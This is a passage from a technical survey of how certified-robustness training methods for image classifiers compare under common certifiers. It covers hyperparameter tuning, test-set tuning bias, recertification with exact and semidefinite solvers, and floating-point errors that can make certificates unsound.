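| CROWN-IBP | 0.85 (10) | 1.00 (8) | 0.70 (5) |
| SABR | 0.67 (11) | 0.84 (12) | 0.39 (7) |
| MTL-IBP | 0.33 (10) | 0.98 (12) | 1.00 (2) |

The average correlation is 0.76, or 0.74 without a case that has only two networks, where the correlation can only be 1 or −1. At 8/255, the correlations range from 0.84 to 1.00, which fits De Palma and colleagues' finding that branch and bound adds little there. At 2/255, the correlation for MTL-IBP is only 0.33. It is based on ten networks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

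The correlations cover only networks on the Pareto fronts, because only those reached the final certification. Most of the 300 trials probably produced worse networks, many of which would rank low under any certifier, so including them would probably raise the correlations. But the faster certifiers may also have wrongly rejected some networks, and we can't tell from the correlations how many. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is incomplete, but argue that the faster certifiers must capture the most important differences because the search found networks that beat earlier results.

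The restriction also gives the correlations a more specific meaning. Along a front built with the fast certifiers, ordinary accuracy falls as certified accuracy under those certifiers rises. A correlation near 1 therefore means that networks with lower ordinary accuracy had higher certified accuracy under branch and bound. This relation was weak for MTL-IBP at 2/255, where some networks with lower ordinary accuracy did better than others under CROWN but no better under branch and bound.

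### How tuning changed the rankings

For each earlier result, Kaulen and colleagues picked a comparable network from their own fronts. The table lists the networks they compared with *CTBENCH* and how much each accuracy changed relative to the *CTBENCH* network.

| Dataset and method | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Change (points) | Certified accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: IBP | 69.18 | +1.69 | 55.99 | 0.00 |
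| CIFAR-10, 2/255: CROWN-IBP | 76.33 | +8.73 | 60.94 | +3.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: SABR | 80.15 | +2.29 | 64.44 | +0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: MTL-IBP | 79.87 | +1.05 | 64.54 | +0.13 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: IBP | 32.12 | +5.35 | 21.60 | +1.78 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: CROWN-IBP | 30.82 | +2.38 | 22.20 | +0.06 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: SABR | 42.10 | +11.52 | 27.42 | +6.46 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: MTL-IBP | 39.75 | +3.78 | 30.67 | +2.94 |

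On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP gained the most. MTL-IBP's lead over it fell from 7.30 to 3.60 points in certified accuracy and from 11.22 to 3.54 points in ordinary accuracy. The new network's certified accuracy of 60.94% is above the old network's attack accuracy of 57.28%, so the new network is more robust on those images and the gain in certified accuracy does not come only from a stronger certifier.

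Two changes to training probably contributed. Recent versions of CROWN-IBP had dropped the ordinary loss on unperturbed images, but the best-certified CROWN-IBP network in the search ended training with about 63% of the weight on that loss. That network also kept the CROWN-IBP bounds until the end of training instead of switching to IBP bounds. At 8/255, by contrast, the settings selected in the search put almost all the weight on IBP bounds by the end.

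On Tiny ImageNet, tuning reversed the order of two methods. The *CTBENCH* intervals correctly showed that its SABR network was less robust than its CROWN-IBP network, but after tuning, SABR led by 5.22 points. De Palma and colleagues had already found SABR badly tuned on this dataset. They reduced its small box from 0.4 to 0.01 times the full radius and penalised large weights more heavily, which raised certified accuracy from the originally published 20.46% to 25.85%. This cut MTL-IBP's lead over SABR from 5.63 points to 0.24. Certifying the original SABR network with a better certifier could not have revealed how much tuning would improve the method.

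The full fronts show that the best method also depends on whether a user prioritizes ordinary or certified accuracy. At the smaller perturbations on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, SABR was best for high ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP gave the best certified accuracy among networks with high ordinary accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP were better when certified accuracy was the priority. The differences at 8/255 were small, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large perturbations has stalled.

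The tuning certifiers may have favoured the older methods, because they included the training certifiers of both IBP and CROWN-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the correlations with the final order were also higher for these two methods than for SABR and MTL-IBP, though the samples are too small to tell whether the difference is real. If it is, the search may have missed more good SABR and MTL-IBP networks, and the gap between old and new methods may be wider than the fronts show. Any such bias did not prevent large improvements on Tiny ImageNet, where SABR and MTL-IBP gained more certified accuracy than the older methods.

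Random seeds are another source of error. The search trained each setting only once, so chance could put a mediocre setting on the front or keep a good one off it. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected CIFAR-10 settings for 2/255 with three seeds each, some settings were worse than others on both accuracies. They treat differences from earlier results as significant only above 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they observed across seeds. By this standard, SABR and MTL-IBP are tied on both accuracies in the CIFAR-10 rows of the table.

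### Tuning on the test set

Most of these results are also biased upward by tuning on the test set, and even a perfect certifier would not remove this bias. De Palma et al. and Kaulen et al. both describe such tuning as common practice and follow it for their main results. The certificates are still valid, so a certified accuracy of 64.54% means the network is provably robust on 6,454 of the 10,000 test images. But the developer chose the network partly because it happened to do well on those images, so the figure is probably too high for new ones.

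A certified accuracy of 64% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.48 percentage points. If ten networks were equally good and their errors independent, the one with the highest measured accuracy would on average look about 0.74 points better than it is. Real networks fail on many of the same images, which makes the effect smaller. Searching over hundreds of networks makes it larger, so methods that receive more tuning benefit more.

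To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search, choosing settings on a validation set of a random 20% of the training images and then evaluating the resulting networks on the test set. At 2/255, the new fronts were worse than the test-tuned ones everywhere for all four methods, and at 8/255 they were worse almost everywhere. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

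They also conclude that earlier papers often underestimated the methods, especially older ones, as Kaulen and colleagues add in a plain-language summary. Poor settings can make a method look worse than it could be, even if choosing settings on the test set makes the chosen network look better than it is.

However, the validation experiment may exaggerate the effect of test-set tuning. Setting aside 20% of the training images leaves 40,000 instead of 50,000, and Kaulen and colleagues do not report retraining with the chosen settings on the full set. If they did not, the smaller training set would probably lower both accuracies even without any bias from tuning. Retraining with the chosen settings on all 50,000 images would separate the two effects.

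De Palma and colleagues did retrain in a smaller experiment. They held out the last 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained networks with five values of α on the rest. They chose the α that gave the smallest sum of the ordinary validation loss and a worst-case validation loss estimated by branch and bound. To save time, they ran branch and bound on only 100 images, for 15 seconds per wrong class. That takes less than four hours per network, so a strong certifier can be practical during tuning if the sample is small. They then retrained with the chosen α on the full training set and evaluated on the test set.

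| ε and loss | α, test-tuned | Ordinary (%) | Certified (%) | α, validation-tuned | Ordinary (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, CC-IBP | 0.01 | 80.09 | 63.78 | 0.01 | 79.95 | 63.70 |
| 2/255, MTL-IBP | 0.004 | 80.11 | 63.24 | 0.007 | 79.26 | 63.33 |
| 8/255, CC-IBP | 0.5 | 53.71 | 35.27 | 0.5 | 53.62 | 35.11 |
| 8/255, MTL-IBP | 0.5 | 53.35 | 35.44 | 0.3 | 57.15 | 33.84 |

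For CC-IBP, both procedures chose the same α, and the results differ by at most 0.16 points. For MTL-IBP, tuning on the validation set gave a different trade-off, with neither network better on both accuracies. Neither case shows a large loss from tuning on separate images, which suggests that the smaller training set may explain part of the drop that Kaulen and colleagues found. But De Palma and colleagues chose only α in this way and kept other settings that they had already tuned on the test set. Choosing among five values of one coefficient also leaves much less room for overfitting than running 300 trials over up to 14 settings.

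## Published comparisons that use a common certifier

Researchers have compared training methods under a common certifier in two ways. Some recertify networks that other groups trained. The weights stay the same, so any change in certified accuracy comes from the certifier. Others retrain networks with every method and then certify them all with the same certifier. Retraining also evens out differences in tuning and code, but it makes the certifier's effect harder to isolate.

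### An exact solver on other groups' networks

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, re-certified networks that the developers of several training methods had shared with them. Their method, mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), describes each ReLU exactly. For an unstable ReLU with output h and an input z between l and u, the constraints are

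h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1

If a = 0, the constraints force h to be 0, and if a = 1, they force h to equal z. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 turns the constraints into the LP relaxation. Each unstable neuron has its own a, and the exact solver has to search over their values. To keep the number of unstable neurons small, Tjeng and colleagues bounded every neuron with interval arithmetic and ran an LP only on those that might still be unstable. They stopped the search after 1,200 seconds per input.

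The table gives some of their results, converted from error rates to accuracies. The last column is the share of images on which neither MILP nor PGD found an error, so it is an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

| Network | ε | Earlier certified accuracy (%) | MILP (%) | Upper limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-trained, small convolutional | 0.3 | 64.97 | 74.21 | 74.21 |
| LP-trained, large convolutional | 0.3 | 58.02 | 75.81 | 75.88 |
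| LP-trained, small convolutional | 0.1 | 94.18 | 95.62 | 95.62 |
| PGD-trained, small convolutional | 0.1 | none | 92.79 | 95.79 |
| PGD-trained, fully connected | 0.1 | 84.59 | 90.26 | 90.26 |
| Grad-NN | 0.1 | 65.23 | 69.19 | 85.64 |

The top two rows compare two networks trained with the same LP-based bound. The small network leads by 6.95 points under that bound, but the large one leads by 1.60 points under MILP, and its true lead is at most 1.67 points. The LP-based bound underestimates robust accuracy by about 9 points on the small network and about 18 on the large one. A common certifier can therefore bias a comparison even when every network was trained with it.

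MILP also allowed a fairer test of adversarial training. Of the two small convolutional networks at ε = 0.1, which have the same architecture, the LP-trained one has 2.83 points higher certified accuracy. The PGD-trained one could still be up to 0.17 points more robust, because MILP couldn't determine whether some of its images were robust. MILP did so for every image on the LP-trained network, in an average of 3.5 seconds. It took 136 seconds per image on the PGD-trained network, because that network had about 546 possibly unstable neurons instead of 121. MILP also gave an answer for every image on the fully connected PGD-trained network, which has only 400 neurons. That network is at least 4.6 points more robust than Grad-NN, which its developers had trained for certification.

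Grad-NN was the hardest of these networks for MILP, which is exact but ran with a time limit. The network's training certifier is weaker, but it proved robustness on 372 images that MILP left unsettled. Combining the two certifiers' results would raise Grad-NN's certified accuracy from 69.19% to 72.91%.

The exact results also show how much an attack can overestimate robust accuracy. On a small LP-trained network at ε = 0.4, accuracy under PGD was 60.78%, while true robust accuracy was 51.02%. At ε = 0.1, the difference was only 0.27 points. Upper limits from PGD alone are therefore less informative at large ε.

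Gowal and colleagues also used an exact solver, with a time limit, when they introduced their version of IBP training in 2018. But the practice did not become standard for IBP-trained networks. Müller and colleagues report that the later IBP and CROWN-IBP networks in their comparison had originally been certified with IBP bounds alone.

### Semidefinite certifiers on adversarially trained networks

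Dathathri and colleagues were testing a certifier, but their results also correct an earlier ranking of training methods. They re-certified the three MNIST networks on which Raghunathan and colleagues had compared certifiers in 2018. The table gives certified accuracy at ε = 0.1. The 2018 column comes from the earlier experiment, and the other columns all use one set of 500 images.

| Network | LP (%) | Semidefinite, 2018 (%) | Semidefinite, 2020 (%) | Attack accuracy (%) |
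|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-NN | 79.4 | 80 | 80.2 | 81.2 |
| Grad-NN | 39.5 | 80 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| PGD-NN | 26.6 | 82 | 91.0 | 93.4 |

The three networks' intervals, each running from the 2020 figure to the attack accuracy, do not overlap, so PGD-NN is the most robust of the three on these images and LP-NN the least. The LP ranked them in the reverse order. The networks were nearly tied in the 2018 figures, although those adjacent in the ranking differ in robust accuracy by at least 4 points. Both semidefinite certifiers solve essentially the same relaxation, but Dathathri and colleagues gave theirs tighter bounds for each neuron, computed with CROWN instead of interval arithmetic. They report that this almost closed the gap to the attack on these networks.

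Earlier LP results for Grad-NN differed widely, with 3% of images certified in 2018 and 42% in Maleki and Adibi's experiment. The LP column's new figure, 39.5%, is close to the second. The earlier results probably differ because "LP" covers several certifiers, which compute the limits for each neuron differently.

Dathathri and colleagues raised certified accuracy on convolutional networks from about 1% to 88% on MNIST and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10. The weights and images were the same, so the gains come entirely from the certifier.

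These increases were too small to rank the CIFAR-10 networks by robustness. Dathathri and colleagues tested four of them at ε = 2/255. For all four, the interval between certified accuracy and attack accuracy contains the range from 47.8% to 53.0%, so the networks could be equally robust. The network with the highest attack accuracy, 64.0%, had the lowest certified accuracy, 32.8%. It was one of the two larger networks, on which the semidefinite bounds were looser. Certification took up to three hours per image on the convolutional networks, which also explains why few evaluators have adopted this certifier.

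Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, compared a semidefinite certifier with branch and bound. Their certifier limits the rank of the matrix in the semidefinite relaxation, usually to 10 or less, which leaves far fewer variables to optimise. It then derives a valid bound from the dual problem. They re-certified MNIST networks that Salman and colleagues used, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and ran the branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN for up to 300 seconds per image.

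They measured perturbations by Euclidean length instead of the largest change to any pixel. The table gives the number of images certified out of the first 1,000 that a network classified correctly.

| Radius | Network | LP | α,β-CROWN | Low-rank semidefinite | No error under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | PGD-trained | 209 | 672 | 762 | 774 |
| 1.0 | LP-trained | 411 | 641 | 730 | 755 |
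| 1.3 | PGD-trained | 25 | 399 | 569 | 614 |
| 1.3 | LP-trained | 61 | 430 | 514 | 612 |
| 1.5 | PGD-trained | 11 | 248 | 411 | 471 |
| 1.5 | LP-trained | 23 | 316 | 391 | 505 |

At radius 1.0, the LP certifies 202 more images for the LP-trained network than for the PGD-trained one, while both stronger certifiers certify more for the PGD-trained network. At 1.3 and 1.5, branch and bound agrees with the LP that the LP-trained network ranks higher, but the semidefinite certifier still ranks the PGD-trained network higher. The intervals do not determine the true order at these two radii, so neither ranking is known to be wrong.

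This is direct evidence that branch and bound with a time limit favors some training methods over others. At radius 1.3, α,β-CROWN took an average of 94 seconds per image on the PGD-trained network and 33 on the LP-trained one, so the PGD-trained network probably lost more certificates to the time limit. The example is somewhat artificial, because both networks were trained to resist bounded changes to each pixel. The 1,000 images may also differ slightly between the networks, since each network misclassifies different ones.

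### Re-certifying the baselines of certified training

In the SABR paper, Müller and colleagues certified their own networks with MN-BaB and quoted published figures for the older methods. Those figures came from certifiers of very different strength: MILP for COLT, a branch-and-bound tool for IBP-R, and IBP bounds for IBP and CROWN-IBP. An appendix replaces some of the quoted figures with results from running MN-BaB on published networks. The table gives both sets for CIFAR-10.

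| ε and method | Main table (%) | MN-BaB, appendix (%) | Attack accuracy (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255: COLT | 60.5 | 61.02 | 66.17 | 78.42 |
| 2/255: CROWN-IBP | 53.97 | 58.19 | 59.58 | 71.27 |
| 2/255: SABR | 62.84 | 62.57 | 65.76 | 79.52 |
| 8/255: COLT | 27.5 | 27.60 | 31.81 | 51.69 |
| 8/255: CROWN-IBP | 33.38 | 33.18 | 33.33 | 45.41 |
| 8/255: IBP | 34.97 | 35.30 | 35.43 | 48.94 |
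| 8/255: SABR | 35.13 | 35.25 | 35.70 | 52.00 |

Only the rows for COLT and IBP clearly compare the same weights, because their ordinary accuracies match the published ones. There the new certifier raised certified accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 points. The gains were small for COLT because its developers had already used a strong certifier, and for IBP because its bounds are tight on IBP-trained networks at 8/255. The large rise was for the CROWN-IBP network, whose ordinary accuracy did not match the published one, so the certifier may not explain all of it. There was no published IBP network to test at 2/255, where the effect might have been larger.

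At ε = 8/255, SABR leads IBP in certified accuracy by 0.16 points in the main table, but IBP leads by 0.05 points under MN-BaB. SABR's true lead in robust accuracy is between −0.18 and 0.40 points, so the two networks are about equally robust. SABR's clear advantage at this ε is its ordinary accuracy, which is 3.06 points higher.

The results in the appendix also don't establish whether SABR or COLT ranks higher at 2/255. SABR's certified accuracy is 1.55 points higher, but its true lead could be anywhere from −3.60 to 4.74 points.

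Müller and colleagues trained networks with different sizes of SABR's small box and certified each with IBP, with a linear relaxation equivalent to CROWN, and with MN-BaB. As the box shrank, certified accuracy fell quickly under IBP. It fell less under the linear relaxation, but smaller boxes still brought no improvement. Under MN-BaB, unlike the other two, certified accuracy rose before it fell. Without a certifier as strong as MN-BaB, the developers would have had little reason to prefer small boxes to ordinary IBP training.

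A comparison does not always need a common certifier. Müller and colleagues also quote results for SortNet, an architecture that has its own form of certificate because its outputs can change only slowly with the input. At ε = 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 40.39%, well above SABR's attack accuracy of 35.70%. SortNet's certificate is sound, so SortNet is the more robust network at this radius. At 2/255, SABR has the higher certified accuracy, 62.57% against 56.94%, but the true order is unknown without an attack on SortNet.

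### Retraining every method

Re-certifying a baseline doesn't correct for poor training, so for *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues retrained six certified training methods and two adversarial ones in a single code base with the same seven-layer architecture. For each method, they tuned the penalty on large weights and a few method-specific settings. They also tried assigning up to 30% of the training loss to ordinary accuracy. Their main results use one fixed random seed, whereas earlier papers had reported the best of three seeds.

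They also corrected faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values by their mean and spread over a batch of training images. In some implementations, the mean and spread changed between the parts of a single training step, so the ordinary and robust losses referred to slightly different networks and could not be combined properly.

The table shows the lead of the best newer method (SABR, TAPS, STAPS or MTL-IBP) over IBP training in certified accuracy, first from published figures and then from *CTBENCH*. The last two columns use attack accuracies to bound the true lead of the *CTBENCH* networks.

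| Dataset and ε | Published lead (points) | *CTBENCH* lead (points) | Smallest true lead (points) | Largest true lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.31 | 11.70 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.74 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 | 7.89 | 8.67 |

The newer methods' lead shrank in all five settings. It is still large at the small perturbations on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, where these methods are certainly more robust. At MNIST 0.3 and CIFAR-10 8/255, the intervals no longer show that they are better.

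Mao and colleagues report that relative error reduction at MNIST 0.3 fell from 8.15% to 2.48%. They divide the difference in error by the newer method's error. Dividing by IBP's error, as is more usual, gives 7.5% and 2.4%. The lead over IBP fell from 52 images in 10,000 to 15. It was smaller still over three seeds, with IBP averaging 93.82% and TAPS 93.90%, both with standard deviations of about 0.1 points. MTL-IBP tied with IBP.

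#### How much of the change came from the certifier

*CTBENCH* changed the certifier, the tuning and the code together. Mao and colleagues consider it impossible to fully separate the effects of tuning and code, but their figures allow the two to be partly separated for IBP training.

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, tuning accounts for most of IBP's gain in certified accuracy. The published figure was 93.10%. The new code and certifiers gave 93.18% with the published settings, and further tuning raised this to 93.80%. Everything other than tuning therefore contributed only 0.08 of the 0.70 points, although the choice of seeds may have hidden part of the effect. The headline fall from 8.15% to 2.48% is thus mainly evidence of poor tuning in earlier baselines, not of bias from the certifier.

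The split is different for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The published IBP figure is 52.85%, and Müller and colleagues state that it was certified with IBP. The CROWN-IBP figure was also certified with IBP, so both methods can go into one table.

| Network and certifier | IBP training (%) | CROWN-IBP training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Published network, IBP | 52.85 | 53.97 |
| Retrained network, IBP | 54.22 | 49.92 |
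| Retrained network, full *CTBENCH* certification | 55.99 | 57.11 |

For IBP training, better training raised certified accuracy by 1.37 points and the stronger certifier raised it by another 1.77. The certifier's contribution would probably have been somewhat different on the published network, which was not available. The training contribution is also uncertain, because certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.68 points across seeds.

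At this ε, nearly all of the fall in MTL-IBP's lead over IBP training comes from the change of certifier. The published lead was 10.39 points. Retraining improved both methods by similar amounts, so the lead would have been 10.19 points if *CTBENCH* had kept IBP as the certifier for the IBP-trained network. Certifying both networks with MN-BaB reduced it to 8.42 points.

For CROWN-IBP training, the net gain is also 3.14 points, but the retrained network is 4.05 points worse than the published one under IBP certification, and the stronger certifier then adds 7.19. Comparing only the published result with the retrained network's result under the stronger certifier would suggest that retraining had improved the baseline.

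The CROWN-IBP network retrained for *CTBENCH* is less robust than an older published one. At 2/255, the older network, which Müller and colleagues re-certified, has a certified accuracy of 58.19%, above the *CTBENCH* network's attack accuracy of 57.28%. At 8/255, the figures are 33.18% and 32.77%. The reason may be that *CTBENCH* uses a variant of CROWN-IBP that takes less compute and bounds the loss as a whole instead of the margin for each class. Kaulen and colleagues later reached 60.94% at 2/255 with more tuning. Evaluators who retrain a baseline should therefore also re-certify the best published network, if one exists.

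Code can matter even more than the certifier. Mao and colleagues trained a smaller five-layer network, apparently for MNIST at 0.3, with the same settings in their own code and in the older code of De Palma and colleagues. IBP training reached a certified accuracy of 92.88% in the new code and 81.81% in the older code, while MTL-IBP reached 92.49% and 91.45%. IBP training led by 0.39 points in the new code but trailed by 9.64 points in the older code. The test favours the new code, because Mao and colleagues had tuned the settings for it, but a common certifier would not have revealed that the ranking depended on the code.

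### The paradox of certified training under a common certifier

Jovanović and colleagues describe the paradox of certified training, in which tighter relaxations give worse results than IBP. Their evidence comes from certifying each network with the relaxation used to train it, which can favour IBP, as the comparison of IBP and DeepZ showed.

Their appendix contains enough data for a fairer test on MNIST. For every network, the interval in the table runs from the highest certified accuracy that any of their five relaxations gave to the accuracy under PGD attack. "Dense" is a network with five fully connected layers, and "Conv" is a small convolutional one.

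| Training relaxation | Dense, ε = 0.1 (%) | Conv, ε = 0.1 (%) | Dense, ε = 0.3 (%) | Conv, ε = 0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 89.5–90.7 | 94.7–95.0 | 74.0–80.8 | 86.8–89.7 |
| hBox | 88.4–90.6 | 92.7–93.0 | 57.0–65.7 | 83.7–87.9 |
| CROWN-IBP | 90.6–91.8 | 93.5–95.2 | 70.5–79.9 | 75.4–84.5 |
| DeepZ | 93.0–95.1 | 95.1–95.7 | 64.2–77.9 | 74.0–87.0 |
| CROWN | 91.6–94.6 | 94.5–95.1 | 57.3–71.7 | 70.2–84.3 |

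The paradox does not appear at ε = 0.1. The dense networks trained with DeepZ and CROWN are both more robust than the IBP-trained one, the DeepZ network by at least 2.3 points. The convolutional network trained with DeepZ is also more robust than the IBP-trained one, though perhaps by only 0.1 points.

At ε = 0.3, the paradox partly holds. The convolutional network trained with IBP is at least 2.5 points more robust than the one trained with CROWN. Jovanović and colleagues trained the IBP network with ten seeds, and even the worst had a certified accuracy of 85.0%, above the CROWN network's attack accuracy. On the dense architecture, the IBP network in the table is also more robust than the CROWN one, but it is the best of ten seeds, and their average of 70.7% would not be enough to show which method is better. On both architectures, it is unclear whether IBP or DeepZ produces the more robust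 network.

The comparison with hBox is the cleanest, because hBox certifies every input that IBP certifies. With hBox as the common certifier at ε = 0.3, the IBP-trained networks reach 74.0% and 86.8%, while the hBox-trained ones reach 57.0% and 83.7%. Training with the looser IBP bound thus gives better results even when hBox is used to evaluate both. Since hBox is never looser than IBP, a perfect optimiser could always do at least as well with it, as Jovanović and colleagues prove. The worse results from hBox training must therefore be due to the optimisation.

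They attribute it to two properties of the training loss. One is the sudden jumps in CROWN's bound, which also occur with hBox. The other is what they call sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound becomes as a function of a step in the first layer's weights. For IBP and hBox, the bound is piecewise linear in the size of the step. For DeepZ and CROWN, it is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can be as high as

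2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹

where M is the number of neurons per layer and B is the number of pairs of ReLU and linear layers after the first such pair. With M = 100 and B = 1, the limit is already 60,000. Functions of this kind can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck. The formula is only an upper bound, and the theory does not explain why the difficulty should matter so much less at small ε.

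Results on CIFAR-10 follow a similar pattern but are less direct evidence. COLT combines a linear relaxation with adversarial search. At 2/255, the COLT network's certified accuracy of 61.02% is higher than the 56.10% attack accuracy of the *CTBENCH* network trained with IBP. At 8/255 the order reverses, and the IBP network's certified accuracy of 35.30% is higher than the COLT network's attack accuracy of 31.81%. The architectures and training procedures differ, so the choice of relaxation may not be the cause of these differences.

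By contrast, when Müller and colleagues replaced IBP with the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds inside SABR's small box, certified accuracy fell from 61.0% to 56.7% in a test on 1,000 images at 2/255. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed. They do not give attack accuracies for this test, so the CROWN-IBP network may be less robust or merely harder to certify.

### Who adopted the practice

The benchmark by Li and colleagues covers randomised smoothing as well as the methods discussed here. Randomised smoothing certifies a classifier that averages its predictions over random noise, and its guarantees hold only with high probability. Certifiers for ordinary networks do not work on such classifiers, so no single certifier could evaluate every method in the benchmark. The benchmark's results for deterministic training are also dated. Mao and colleagues note that its best certified accuracies are 89% on MNIST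 at 0.3 and 51% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while more recent networks exceed 93% and 62%.

From SABR onwards, developers of new training methods have usually certified their own networks with branch and bound but quoted older figures for other methods. The developers of TAPS and MTL-IBP did the same, although De Palma and colleagues also retrained SABR on Tiny ImageNet. *CTBENCH* in 2025 and the study by Kaulen and colleagues in 2026 were the first to retrain methods on a large scale and evaluate them with a common certifier.

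| Study | Networks | Certifier and time limit per input | Treatment of baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tjeng and colleagues | LP-trained, gradient-trained and PGD-trained, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | MILP, 1,200 seconds | Re-certified |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Three small MNIST networks | Semidefinite relaxation, about 25 minutes on average | Same weights under every certifier |
| Li and colleagues | Deterministic and randomised methods | Many | Benchmark without a new training method |
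| Dathathri and colleagues | Mostly PGD-trained, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Semidefinite relaxation, up to 15 minutes (fully connected) or 3 hours (convolutional) | Same weights under LP and semidefinite certifiers |
| Jovanović and colleagues | Five relaxations, four datasets | Training relaxation; all five on MNIST in an appendix | Retrained |
| Müller and colleagues, main table | SABR | MN-BaB | Quoted |
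| Müller and colleagues, appendix | COLT, CROWN-IBP, IBP and SABR, CIFAR-10 | MN-BaB | Re-certified |
| Chiu and Zhang | Three small MNIST networks | Low-rank semidefinite relaxation; α,β-CROWN, 300 seconds | Re-certified |
| Mao, Müller and colleagues (TAPS) | TAPS and STAPS | Branch and bound | Quoted |
| De Palma and colleagues | MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP | Branch and bound | Mostly quoted, some retrained |
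| Mao and colleagues (*CTBENCH*) | Six certified and two adversarial methods | IBP, CROWN-IBP, then MN-BaB, 1,000 seconds | Retrained |
| Kaulen and colleagues | IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 300 on MNIST | Retrained |

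## When a certifier accepts inputs that are not robust

All of these comparisons rely on certified accuracy as a lower limit on true robust accuracy, which holds only if the certifier is sound. A faulty certifier can issue false certificates. A certificate is false if the network misclassifies some point in the perturbation set. If F is the share of test inputs with false certificates, then

reported certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy + F

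and a comparison is biased toward the network with more false certificates.

### What a soundness proof leaves out

A soundness proof concerns an algorithm that works with exact real numbers on a network defined as a mathematical function. In practice, the certifier is a program with finite precision, and other software runs the network. The certifier may round a slightly negative bound to a positive one, or a programming error may make it compute something other than the algorithm in the proof. Even a correct certificate may not apply to the deployed network, because rounding makes that network compute a slightly different function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that the common file formats for networks hide most implementation details, including number types and numerical optimisations.

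Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a sum that shows how rounding can matter. Single precision, a common 32-bit number format, keeps 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it can't represent odd integers, so it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. Now suppose a network's worst-case margin is

0.5 − [(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴]

The exact margin is −0.5, so the network is not robust. In single precision, the bracket becomes 0 and the margin becomes 0.5, so a certifier that computes the margin this way wrongly certifies the network as robust.

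With the signs reversed, the error is in the deployed network. The margin [(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴] − 0.5 is exactly 0.5, so a certifier with exact arithmetic correctly certifies the mathematical network, but a copy running in single precision computes −0.5 and predicts the wrong class. Double precision gives the right sign in both cases, as does single precision if it subtracts the two large numbers before adding 1.

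### Rounding in ordinary and manipulated networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, obtained false certificates from an exact certifier on networks that nobody had tampered with. They used MIPVerify, the MILP certifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on two small adversarially trained networks, one for MNIST at ε = 0.1 and one for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. For each network, they took 32 certified test images and darkened each one until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then used MIPVerify to find a near-worst point in the perturbation set and changed that point at random, by about 2 × 10⁻⁷ at a time, looking for a point that the network misclassified when run. Across five standard implementations of the network's convolutions, this succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. One implementation, which trades accuracy for speed, accounted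 for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard had moved each image to the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so the 82 cases do not mean that a quarter of ordinary certificates are false. The search was certain to succeed only when the running network's margin at the near-worst point was below about 8 × 10⁻⁷, and few test images are likely to have a margin that small. A looser certifier also has some protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, and Jia and Rinard could fool it only with a network whose weights they had constructed for the purpose.

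Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates on ordinary test images. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the difference between two scores can change as the input moves. It certifies an input if the correct class leads every other class by more than the constant times ε, where ε limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The certifier's arithmetic is exact, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. On networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, Murray ran PGD on every certified test image at the usual ε and found no false certificates. False certificates did exist for specially chosen inputs at ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is too small to matter in practice.

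Murray then added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer, much as the example above does with 2²⁴. The network's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certified images now had false certificates. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST (2.5% of the certified images) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The true numbers may be higher.

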